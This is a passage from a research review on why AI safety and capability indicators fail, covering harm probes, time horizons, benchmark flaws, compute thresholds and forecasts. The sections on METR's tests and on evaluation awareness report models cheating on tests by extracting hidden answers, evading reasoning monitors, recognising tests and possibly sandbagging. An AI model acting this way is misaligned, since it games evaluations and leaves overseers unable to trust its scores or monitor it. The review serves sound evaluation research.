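Much of the detection described so far relies on the text of requests, but developers can also examine what happens inside the model. As a model processes a request, it produces long lists of numbers called *hidden states*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict something, such as whether the request is harmful. Probes require little extra computation because the model has already calculated the hidden states.

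In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether such probes detect harm or just something that accompanies it in the training data. They used seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 4 and 72 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They trained a support vector machine on the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each request. Its task was to separate harmless instructions from harmful requests. The harmless instructions came from the public dataset Alpaca, and the harmful requests came from one of two other public datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

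On held-out requests from the same datasets, the probes were right at least 98.8% of the time. The researchers then tried three datasets that they had not used in training:

| Test data | Kind of request | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same datasets as in training | Both | 98.8–100% |
| Dolly | Harmless | 79.2–95.2% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 0–30.5% |
| AdvBench | Harmful | 0.4–43.4% |

The probes' accuracy on unfamiliar requests fell by 4 to 21 percentage points for harmless requests and by 56 to 99 points for harmful ones. They classified most of these requests as harmless, whatever their content. The problem persisted in larger models. With the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, a probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions missed every harmful request in HarmBench and wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless requests in Dolly.

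On new data, a flag was only weak evidence that a request was harmful. One measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is the share of harmful requests flagged divided by the share of harmless ones flagged. A probe that is right 99.5% of the time on both harmful and harmless requests has a ratio of 199. In the best combination of model, training data and new test data, the probe caught 41.7% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 14% of harmless ones, a ratio of about 3. In several other combinations the ratio was below 1, so a flag made it less likely that a request was harmful.

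These figures depend on one cut-off for each probe. A probe might still score harmful requests higher than harmless ones even if nearly all scores fall below the cut-off. A team could then recover some accuracy by moving the cut-off, but it would need labelled examples of the new requests to know where to put it.

### What the probes had learned

Wang and colleagues first compared the probes with a method that only counts words and short phrases. On familiar data, the counting method's accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. This shows that the familiar test was too easy to distinguish a good detector from a crude one, though it doesn't prove that the probes used the same clues as the counting method.

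The next experiment separated the form of a request from its meaning. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. A detector that responds to harm should classify these new requests as harmless. The probes had recognised 98.6% to 100% of the original requests, but they correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the harmless versions. They flagged most of the rest because the sentences still had the form of the harmful ones.

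GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions so that they no longer had the same form. Accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%, which supports the explanation that the probes had learned the form. Some of the errors on the first rewriting may also reflect odd wording, because GPT-4o had been told to choose words that sounded or looked like the originals.

The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of safe questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program). Other simple classifiers did little better on the rewritten requests, and using hidden states from the first or middle layer led to similar failures on new data.

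The probes had kept variables that predicted the training labels but had little to do with harm, as the selection methods described earlier can. Alpaca and the harmful datasets differ in style as well as in danger, so a probe could separate them by style alone.

### The case for probes

The same experiments suggest that the models can distinguish harm from its usual wording. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether requests were safe, the models classified between 96.5% and 100% correctly, including requests from HarmBench and AdvBench. So the information was probably available, and the probes had failed to use it. But the researchers report this test only for the original public datasets, so it doesn't show how well the models would have handled the questions about bread or Python.

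The training data was also narrow. Each probe was trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset, with at most 500 examples from each, nearly all in English. A developer can train probes on a far wider range of requests, including harmless ones that resemble harmful ones.

*Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, January 2026) reported better results. Its probes also failed when conditions changed, especially when they were trained on short texts and used on long ones. New designs fixed much of the problem with length, but reliable performance across different conditions also required varied training data. The cheapest accurate system combined a probe with a language model instructed to classify the request. Google used the findings when it added misuse probes to public versions of Gemini. Anthropic also expanded its use of probes after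 studying the 832 banned accounts.

These results suggest that a probe can work outside its training data if a team designs and trains it to do so. High accuracy on held-out requests from the same datasets doesn't show that the probe works on other data. A better test would use datasets, languages and kinds of misuse that were left out of training entirely, and include harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones.

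### What malware researchers learned about time

Security researchers have dealt with detectors that fail on new cases for much longer. Some published classifiers for telling malicious Android apps from harmless ones have F1 scores as high as 0.99. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that mistakes in the tests commonly inflate such scores. They re-examined three classifiers using 129,000 apps that spanned more than three years.

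One mistake is to split apps from different dates into training and test data at random. If a new family of malicious apps appears in June, a random split puts some of the family in the training data and some in the test data, so the classifier has been trained on close relatives of the apps it must identify. A classifier trained in January and used in June would not have had those examples. The random test therefore measures how well the classifier would work if its developers could train it on apps from the future.

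If the malicious apps are newer than the harmless ones, the classifier can also separate them by signs of age, such as the version of Android they were written for. It would then appear better at detecting malware than it is.

Pendlebury and colleagues also criticise tests with an unrealistic share of malware. A classifier that catches 90% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 0.94 if half the apps are malicious, 0.87 if one in ten is, and 0.46 if one in a hundred is.

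Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for testing malware detectors. Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data, the malicious and harmless apps must come from the same period, and the test data must contain a realistic share of malware. They also recommend reporting a score for each successive period, such as a month. They summarise these scores as the area under the curve of scores over time, divided by the length of the test.

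For example, one classifier might score 0.95, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.45 in four successive months, while another scores 0.75 every month. The first starts higher, but its average by this method is 0.73, slightly below the other's 0.75. A team that plans to retrain its classifier after two months should still prefer the first, so it needs the monthly scores as well as the average.

Retraining helps only if someone can label new cases quickly enough. One approach, *active learning*, has people label the cases the classifier is least certain about. An extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may not stay consistent over time even with retraining.

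AI companies face the same problem with far fewer known cases. The 832 banned accounts work out to fewer than 70 a month. If a detector catches 90% of the misuse in a sample of that size, chance alone will often move the monthly figure by 4 percentage points or more. A gradual decline could therefore continue for months before anyone could be confident it was real. The banned accounts are also a poor test set for the detectors that found them. A fair test needs cases found some other way, such as through outside tips.

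### What a rising incident count can mean

Public incident databases don't depend on any one company's detectors. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects news and other reports of harm involving AI, and its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. Stanford University's AI Index used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

A count like this combines several quantities:

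recorded incidents = incidents × share that someone notices × share of those that reach the database

Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in one year. People notice 10% of them and half of those reach the database, so it records 50. The next year there are 1,200 incidents. People notice 15% of them and 60% of those reach the database, so it records 108. The recorded count more than doubles, although incidents rise by only 20%.

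Many things can raise the last two shares, including more journalists writing about AI, better search tools for editors, a broader definition of an incident and new laws that require companies to report incidents. Editors may also add old incidents they had missed. Even if the number of incidents really has risen, the use of AI may have grown faster, which would mean that each use has become safer. Anthropic's rising number of bans is hard to interpret for similar reasons, although Anthropic finds the misuse with its own detectors.

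Some of the distortion is easy to remove. Analysts can count incidents by the date they happened, not the date someone entered them, and compare years only after allowing each the same amount of time for reports to arrive. Otherwise the latest year will look too safe because some reports haven't arrived yet. Counting incidents rather than news articles also prevents one famous case from being counted dozens of times.

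Analysts can use a comparison series to estimate a change in reporting effort. Suppose recorded cases of AI-assisted fraud rise from 40 to 100. Over the same period, news reports of ordinary fraud rise by half, although police and victim surveys find no more ordinary fraud than before. If press attention to both kinds of fraud grew equally, the adjusted figure for AI-assisted fraud is 100 ÷ 1.5, or about 67, which is a rise of two thirds instead of 150%. The adjustment is too small if journalists have become especially interested in AI.

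Two independent databases allow another check, which biologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For incidents, the estimate is:

total incidents ≈ (number in A × number in B) ÷ number in both

| | Database A | Database B | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60 | 50 | 20 | 150 |
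| Second year | 120 | 100 | 80 | 150 |

Each database has doubled in size, but their overlap has quadrupled, so the estimated total number of incidents hasn't changed. The two databases now contain a larger share of that total.

The method assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. Databases that draw on the same newspapers break this assumption. They will share many incidents just because those incidents made the news, so the estimate will be too low. A better pair would have different sources, such as press reports and confidential reports from companies. Even then, the estimate leaves out incidents that neither source could have picked up, such as a fraud whose victims don't know that they lost money or that AI played a part.

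## Why do good indicators stop working?

A well-chosen indicator can stop working within a year because its link to the target depends on conditions that keep changing. Users find new tasks for a model, developers train it differently, and engineers adjust the filter that produces the flags. *Distribution shift* is the statistical term for a difference between the data a team used to choose an indicator and the data it later applies the indicator to.

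### Three kinds of shift

Let X be the indicator and Y the target. There are two ways to break down how often each combination of them occurs:

P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X)

P(X and Y) = P(Y) × P(X given Y)

Statisticians define three cases by which part changes. A label here means a verified answer, such as an investigator's verdict on an account.

| Case | What changes | What stays the same | Can a team see it without fresh labels? |
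|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the inputs | P(Y given X) | Yes |
| Label shift | P(Y), how common the target is | P(X given Y) | Only by assuming that P(X given Y) is still the same |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X), the relation between the two | Sometimes P(X) | Often not |

Figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on how its researchers use coding agents, show how covariate shift could make a success rate misleading. The agents succeeded by themselves at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If researchers gave the agents only these two kinds of task, and the share of monitoring tasks rose from 20% to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI could spot this by counting the tasks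 of each kind, and correct for it by comparing success rates within each kind.

For label shift, take the account filter from the start, which catches 95% of misused accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. When one account in 10,000 is misused, it flags about 1% of all accounts. If that figure rises to 1.94% and the filter's two error rates haven't changed, the team can work out the new share of misused accounts:

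(0.0194 − 0.01) ÷ (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.01

Misuse has become a hundred times as common, and about half of all flags are now correct, up from fewer than one in a hundred.

Concept shift could also cause the same rise. If ordinary users start writing in a way that raises the filter's false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.93%, the filter will flag 1.94% of accounts without any increase in misuse. The flag counts are the same in both cases, so the team can't tell which has happened without investigating a sample of the flagged accounts.

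### When a test runs out of hard tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known indicator, the *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures task difficulty, not the model's working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

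METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays experts to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates instead. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve, which one can write as:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h ÷ t)))

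Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply the model's success falls each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If h is two hours and b is 0.6, the model should complete 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR can locate the 50% point only if the suite has enough tasks that the model fails. Suppose a model completes 80% of eight-hour tasks and the suite has hardly any longer ones. Its horizon is about 40 hours if the slope b is 0.6, but 23 hours if b is 0.9 and 88 hours if b is 0.4. Only longer tasks could show which value of b is right.

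METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on this suite, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. A model that scores above 16 hours may well be able to do longer tasks, but the suite can't measure how much longer.

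A month later, how METR scored cheating made even more difference. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

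| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, which is its standard method | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Not at all | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

When a model cheats on a task, evaluators can count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success, or discard it. None of these is clearly the right way to measure capability. Counting a failure makes the time horizon too short if the model could have solved the task honestly, while counting a success makes it too long if the model couldn't have. Discarding the attempts avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

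METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That is a sensible guess for one model, but a team that relies on the trend whenever its test fails will miss a sudden departure from it.

### Problems with human time as a unit

Tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

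The human times are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for random errors in them might cut the longest 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out no cut at all or a cut of 60%. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, and this raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times hardly changed in this reanalysis, so the errors matter more to a team whose threshold is a particular number of hours than to one following the trend.

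A time horizon also applies only to tasks like those used to measure it. METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Unlike most office work, METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's own records of real research tasks. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimate was 33 times the length of task that agents completed at OpenAI and 41 times the length at Google. Part of this gap arises because METR's task times are for people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figures and inferred the benchmark horizon from a general capability score. Even so, a gap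 this large is a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to AI.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Tasks like this leave plenty of room to measure improvement, but people have to judge the results, which makes the scores slower to produce and harder to reproduce.

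### Tests with faults or leaked answers

Software can mark coding benchmarks automatically, but the marking can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, mostly bugs, from public projects. A model changes the code, and tests hidden from it check whether the change works.

OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark in February 2026. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that some of the problems were in frontier models' training data. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

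The audit concentrated on problems that models failed, so the share of problems with flawed tests is probably lower across the whole benchmark. Even so, the 82 flawed problems it found (59.4% of 138) make up about 16% of the full 500. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score no more than 84%. Some correct solutions pass by luck, and a model that has seen the original fix can reproduce exactly what the tests require. Near the top of the scale, a model may therefore score higher because it remembers more of the original fixes.

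Flawed tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel out. Flawed tests also cause a larger share of failures as models improve. If 5% of the problems on a test are impossible to pass, they cause 10% of the failures of a model that scores 50%, but about 71% of the failures of a model that scores 93%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as a replacement, and has since audited it too. A team that replaces a test because it has faults needs to inspect the new one just as closely, especially the problems that the best models fail.

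### Training compute after reasoning models

Training compute once gave a fairly good idea of how capable a model would be. A common approximation for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. For years, developers improved models mainly by increasing the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

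Reasoning models weakened the link between training compute and capability, as they did for perplexity. Developers now get large gains from later training, often with much less computing power, and from letting a model work for longer on each answer. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on ExploitGym when it had more time, with no extra training compute. This is concept shift, because the same amount of training compute now goes with a different level of capability. Discovering the shift required testing the models as well as tracking their training compute.

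Recent progress at Anthropic is consistent with this. Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation that found Anthropic's internal capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to the use of AI in research. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Even if they are right, compute could still be no better an indicator than before, because spending covers more than training runs.

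Lawmakers still use compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, unless its developer successfully argues otherwise. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and also counts operations from later training, which fixes part of the problem. But neither threshold includes the compute a model uses to answer. The 100-billion-parameter model above would fall below both thresholds however long its users let it reason.

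The EU can also designate a model below the compute limit as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities. That makes the limit more like the first filter that the Frontier Model Forum supports, provided that regulators look at smaller models.

### Models that recognise tests

An evaluation is informative only if a model behaves in the test as it would in real use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given a random pair with one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would assign the test transcript a higher probability of being a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

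Newer models seem more aware that they are being tested. METR saw substantial awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the test environment. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's November 2026 finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Signs of awareness are also an imperfect indicator, since a model may recognise a test without writing about it.

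Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test:

observed rate = real rate × share of tests it doesn't recognise

Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it does recognise. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 1% of them. If the next version recognises 96%, they will see misbehaviour in only 0.2%, so the model will appear five times safer even though it behaves just as badly in real use.

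A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. To find out whether this recognition changes its behaviour, testers can compare how it behaves in tests it seems to recognise and in other tests, or they can replay tasks from real use.

Capability scores could also be wrong if a model deliberately does badly, which is known as sandbagging. thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's results on some biology tests fell slightly and worries that this could be sandbagging. A small fall could also be chance, so it isn't strong evidence. METR finds GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI's monitoring caught it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

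### When people aim at the measure

*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." ("Target" here means a goal, not the hidden thing that an indicator is meant to reveal.) Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens:

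- *Regressional*: choosing the highest score also selects for luck. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model with a random error of 4 points and reports the best result, the score will be about 6 points too high on average.
- *Extremal*: a relation that held over the usual range fails at extreme values. A model that refuses more harmful requests is usually safer, but one that refuses almost everything is just useless, and its users may switch to a less careful competitor.
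- *Causal*: someone changes an indicator that doesn't cause the target, for instance by banning prepaid cards to stop fraud.
- *Adversarial*: someone with a different goal exploits the measure. Spammers reword their messages to get past a filter, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated to pass METR's tasks.

Each cause of failure has its own remedy. A fresh test of the chosen model corrects for luck, but an adversary will adapt to that test too once its contents become known.

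Time horizons face this kind of pressure because companies care about them. Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting to outdo each other's scores. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's 2025 estimates used only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered for the best models that year, and that the task topics were public. A developer that trained its model on those topics, even unintentionally, could have lengthened the model's time horizon. Solving three more of those tasks would have raised the success rate in that range by 21 percentage points. One reader objected that the overall trend also rests on six years of results and on similar trends in other data. This is a good defence of the trend, but any one model's score could still be inflated.

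For dangerous capabilities, developers may instead be under pressure to get low scores, because a model that stays below a threshold avoids extra safeguards. Training a model on the indicator can be even worse. If OpenAI penalised its models for writing down bad intentions in their reasoning, the models might stop writing them down but still act on them. METR lists OpenAI's decision not to train against the reasoning as one of the company's good safety practices.

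### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is a well-documented example of a failed public health indicator. Launched in 2008, it used people's searches to estimate how many visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) arrived about two weeks late, so a reliable estimate from searches would have saved time.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) examines what went wrong with Google Flu Trends. Google had searched 50 million search terms for the best matches to 1,152 data points from the CDC. With about 43,000 candidate terms for every data point, many would fit well by luck. Others fit because they were seasonal. Searches about high school basketball, for example, rise in winter, as flu does. Google's engineers removed such terms by hand, but Lazer and colleagues describe the first version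 as still partly a winter detector. Some seasonal signals evidently remained, because Flu Trends missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

Google updated the formula in 2009, but from August 2011 the new version overestimated flu in 100 out of 108 weeks. In early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. Some people blamed alarming news coverage, which makes healthy people search for flu. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed that season but note that it can't explain more than two years of overestimates.

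"The Parable of Google Flu" suggests that changes to Google's own search product may have made Google Flu Trends less accurate. In 2011 Google started suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it started showing possible diagnoses for searches on symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes could increase flu searches even if no more people were sick. Outsiders couldn't confirm this explanation because Google never published the full list of search terms that Flu Trends used.

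The pandemic changed when flu occurred, which exposed the search terms that had tracked the season rather than flu. The product changes also altered how searches related to flu. A team that monitors requests to an AI model has a similar problem because its own company keeps changing the product that generates the data.

Google kept getting new CDC figures to check Flu Trends against, and the errors were persistent enough that last week's error helped predict this week's. A simple projection from the CDC's old figures was more accurate than Flu Trends, with an average error of 0.31 compared with 0.49. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches still contained useful information, but using it required continually correcting the estimates against the CDC's data.

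### Keeping an indicator in working order

Covariate shift, a change in the inputs, is the easiest kind of shift to monitor. A team can train a classifier to tell last year's requests from this month's. If the classifier is right only about half the time, the inputs have hardly changed. If it is right 90% of the time, the team should find out what is different. Many differences will be harmless, such as fewer requests from students during the holidays.

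The team has to keep labeling new cases to detect concept shift. If investigators check 100 random flagged accounts each month, they will probably notice when the share of correct flags falls from 50% to 30%, but a fall to 45% could be due to chance. They also need to keep checking a sample of unflagged accounts to see whether the filter misses new kinds of misuse.

When a team replaces a test, it should run the old and new versions on the same models for a while to link their scales. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on the old test and 10, 25 and 40 on the new one. The results fit this line:

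new score = 0.75 × old score − 20

An old threshold of 70 then corresponds to 32.5 on the new test. Three models are too few for much confidence, and the link is unreliable for models that score above 80 on the old test. It also assumes that both tests measure the same ability. Most importantly, the team has to link the tests before the old one saturates, because it can't fit a line to models that all score 99% on the old test.

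When METR expanded its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, it compared the old and new suites. METR (2026) attributed the changes in models' time horizons mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and only slightly to its new testing software. Without that comparison, readers could have thought the models themselves had changed.

Replacements are becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million. A team may have to use experts' estimates of how long the tasks take instead, which are cheaper but add to the uncertainty.

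Some test items should stay secret. If a model scores 80% on the public items and 60% on private ones of equal difficulty, the public answers have probably leaked into its training data. Running a private test can expose its questions, because the company that hosts the model receives them. For open-source models, METR uses only hosts that can promise not to keep the data. Testers also need new secret items from time to time, since developers can learn from repeated results even if they never see the questions.

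A team should decide what would make it retire an indicator before it has a reason to prefer keeping or dropping it. It could commit to replacing a test when the best model passes 90%, when an audit finds that flaws in the test cause most of the remaining failures, or when a reasonable change in scoring would move a model across a threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol's result would have met the last condition for any threshold between 12 and 270 hours. A retired test can still be useful for weaker models, which still fail some of its tasks.

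The team also has to decide what to assume until the replacement test is ready, because a test can saturate as quickly as Cybench did. The team can't use a high score on the old test to rule out that a model has crossed the next threshold, so a cautious team would assume that it has.

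## How well have forecasts of AI capability and misuse held up?

A team waiting for a replacement test may have to rely on a forecast of what the next models will be able to do. Forecasts are also useful because safeguards take time to build, and nobody can test a model before it exists.

### Two methods, and how to grade them

Forecasters can extend a trend, by fitting a curve to past results and continuing it, or they can ask people for predictions. Extending a trend requires no theory of why AI improves, but it assumes that progress will keep the same pace. People can consider things that aren't in the data yet, such as a new training method or a shortage of chips.

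But people's answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that full automation also requires companies to put the machines to use. They add that different wordings of the same definition can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. (Language models drafted most of this review for the research organisation RAND, and people directed and checked the work.)

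A fair grade requires a question with a date and a clear rule for deciding the answer, a stated probability or range, and a yardstick that stays the same until the date arrives. A common way to grade probabilities is the *Brier score*:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a 70% forecast scores 0.09 and a 20% forecast scores 0.64. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. One result can't show that the 20% forecast was a mistake, since events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Graders therefore need many questions to judge a forecaster.

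Even professionals can get the question wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts. It corrected *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched its regular panel, after readers noticed a problem with a question that asked what panel members would later conclude but did not ask for a probability. Someone who expects 30% of a panel to call progress rapid may not think rapid progress has a 30% chance.

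Benchmark scores also depend on how the test is run. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) measured a score of about 33% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simple agent software, while the same model scored 62.2% with the best public software. The paper therefore makes separate forecasts for simple agents and for the best available ones.

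### How much the window matters

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is a popular indicator to extend. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. A doubling time converts into yearly growth like this:

growth in one year = 2^(365 ÷ doubling time in days)

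METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on where the data begin. The last column below shows how long the time horizon would take, at each rate, to grow from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to a 40-hour working week.

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to reach 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 570 days |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 381 days |
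| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 259 days |

Two planners could therefore use the same measurements and expect week-long tasks in 19 months or in less than nine.

A trend fitted to a long period draws on more models but averages over different ways of improving them, while one fitted to a short period reflects current methods but draws on few models. METR's confidence interval for the time horizon's doubling time is 107 to 161 days using data since 2023, and METR gives no interval for data since 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the first sign of faster growth in 2024 came from only six data points.

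The estimated doubling time also depends on the tasks used. With its older set of tasks, METR had estimated that time horizons doubled every 165 days since 2023 and every 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so its estimate for the whole period since 2019 mixes results from old and new tasks.

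In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. This is about a third of one doubling, so it affects the trend much less than the choice of time window does. A later chart by Dror Poleg, with data up to April 2026, shows METR's fitted doubling time as about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

The 89-day figure has less support. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, also analyses METR's data, but at an 80% success rate. It estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about 128 days, since late 2024. Some of the difference may come from the success rate and the choice of models.

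METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, on its old set of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models when METR published its original paper, had a horizon of 56 minutes. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 137 minutes nine months later, and doubling every four months to about 266. METR measured 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is much closer to the faster pace. But the confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the measurement rules out neither pace.

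### Forecasts and what happened

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with later events. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts by the institute's regular panel of scores on hard programming problems, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute asked 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

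Pimpale and colleagues instead extended trends. They first fitted a straight line through the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. They then converted the ratings into test scores with an S-shaped curve, because scores tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. If a score rises from 10% to 20% in a year, extending a straight line gives 40% two years later, while an S-curve gives 56%. When they tried the method on older models, its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates.

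| Source | Forecast | Made | Outcome | Did the yardstick change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by mid-2025: superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | 2022 | It did, in July 2025 | New problems every year |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI matches the top team of virologists: most said after 2030 | Before April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 did, by April 2025 | No |
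| Pimpale and colleagues | Best Cybench score of 66% in January 2026 and 90% around December 2026 | February 2025 | 55% in late 2025, 100% by April 2026 | Partly: different exercises and tools |
| AISI | Length of hacking tasks doubles every 8 months | November 2025 | 4.7 months by February 2026, then faster still | Models nearly reached its ceiling |
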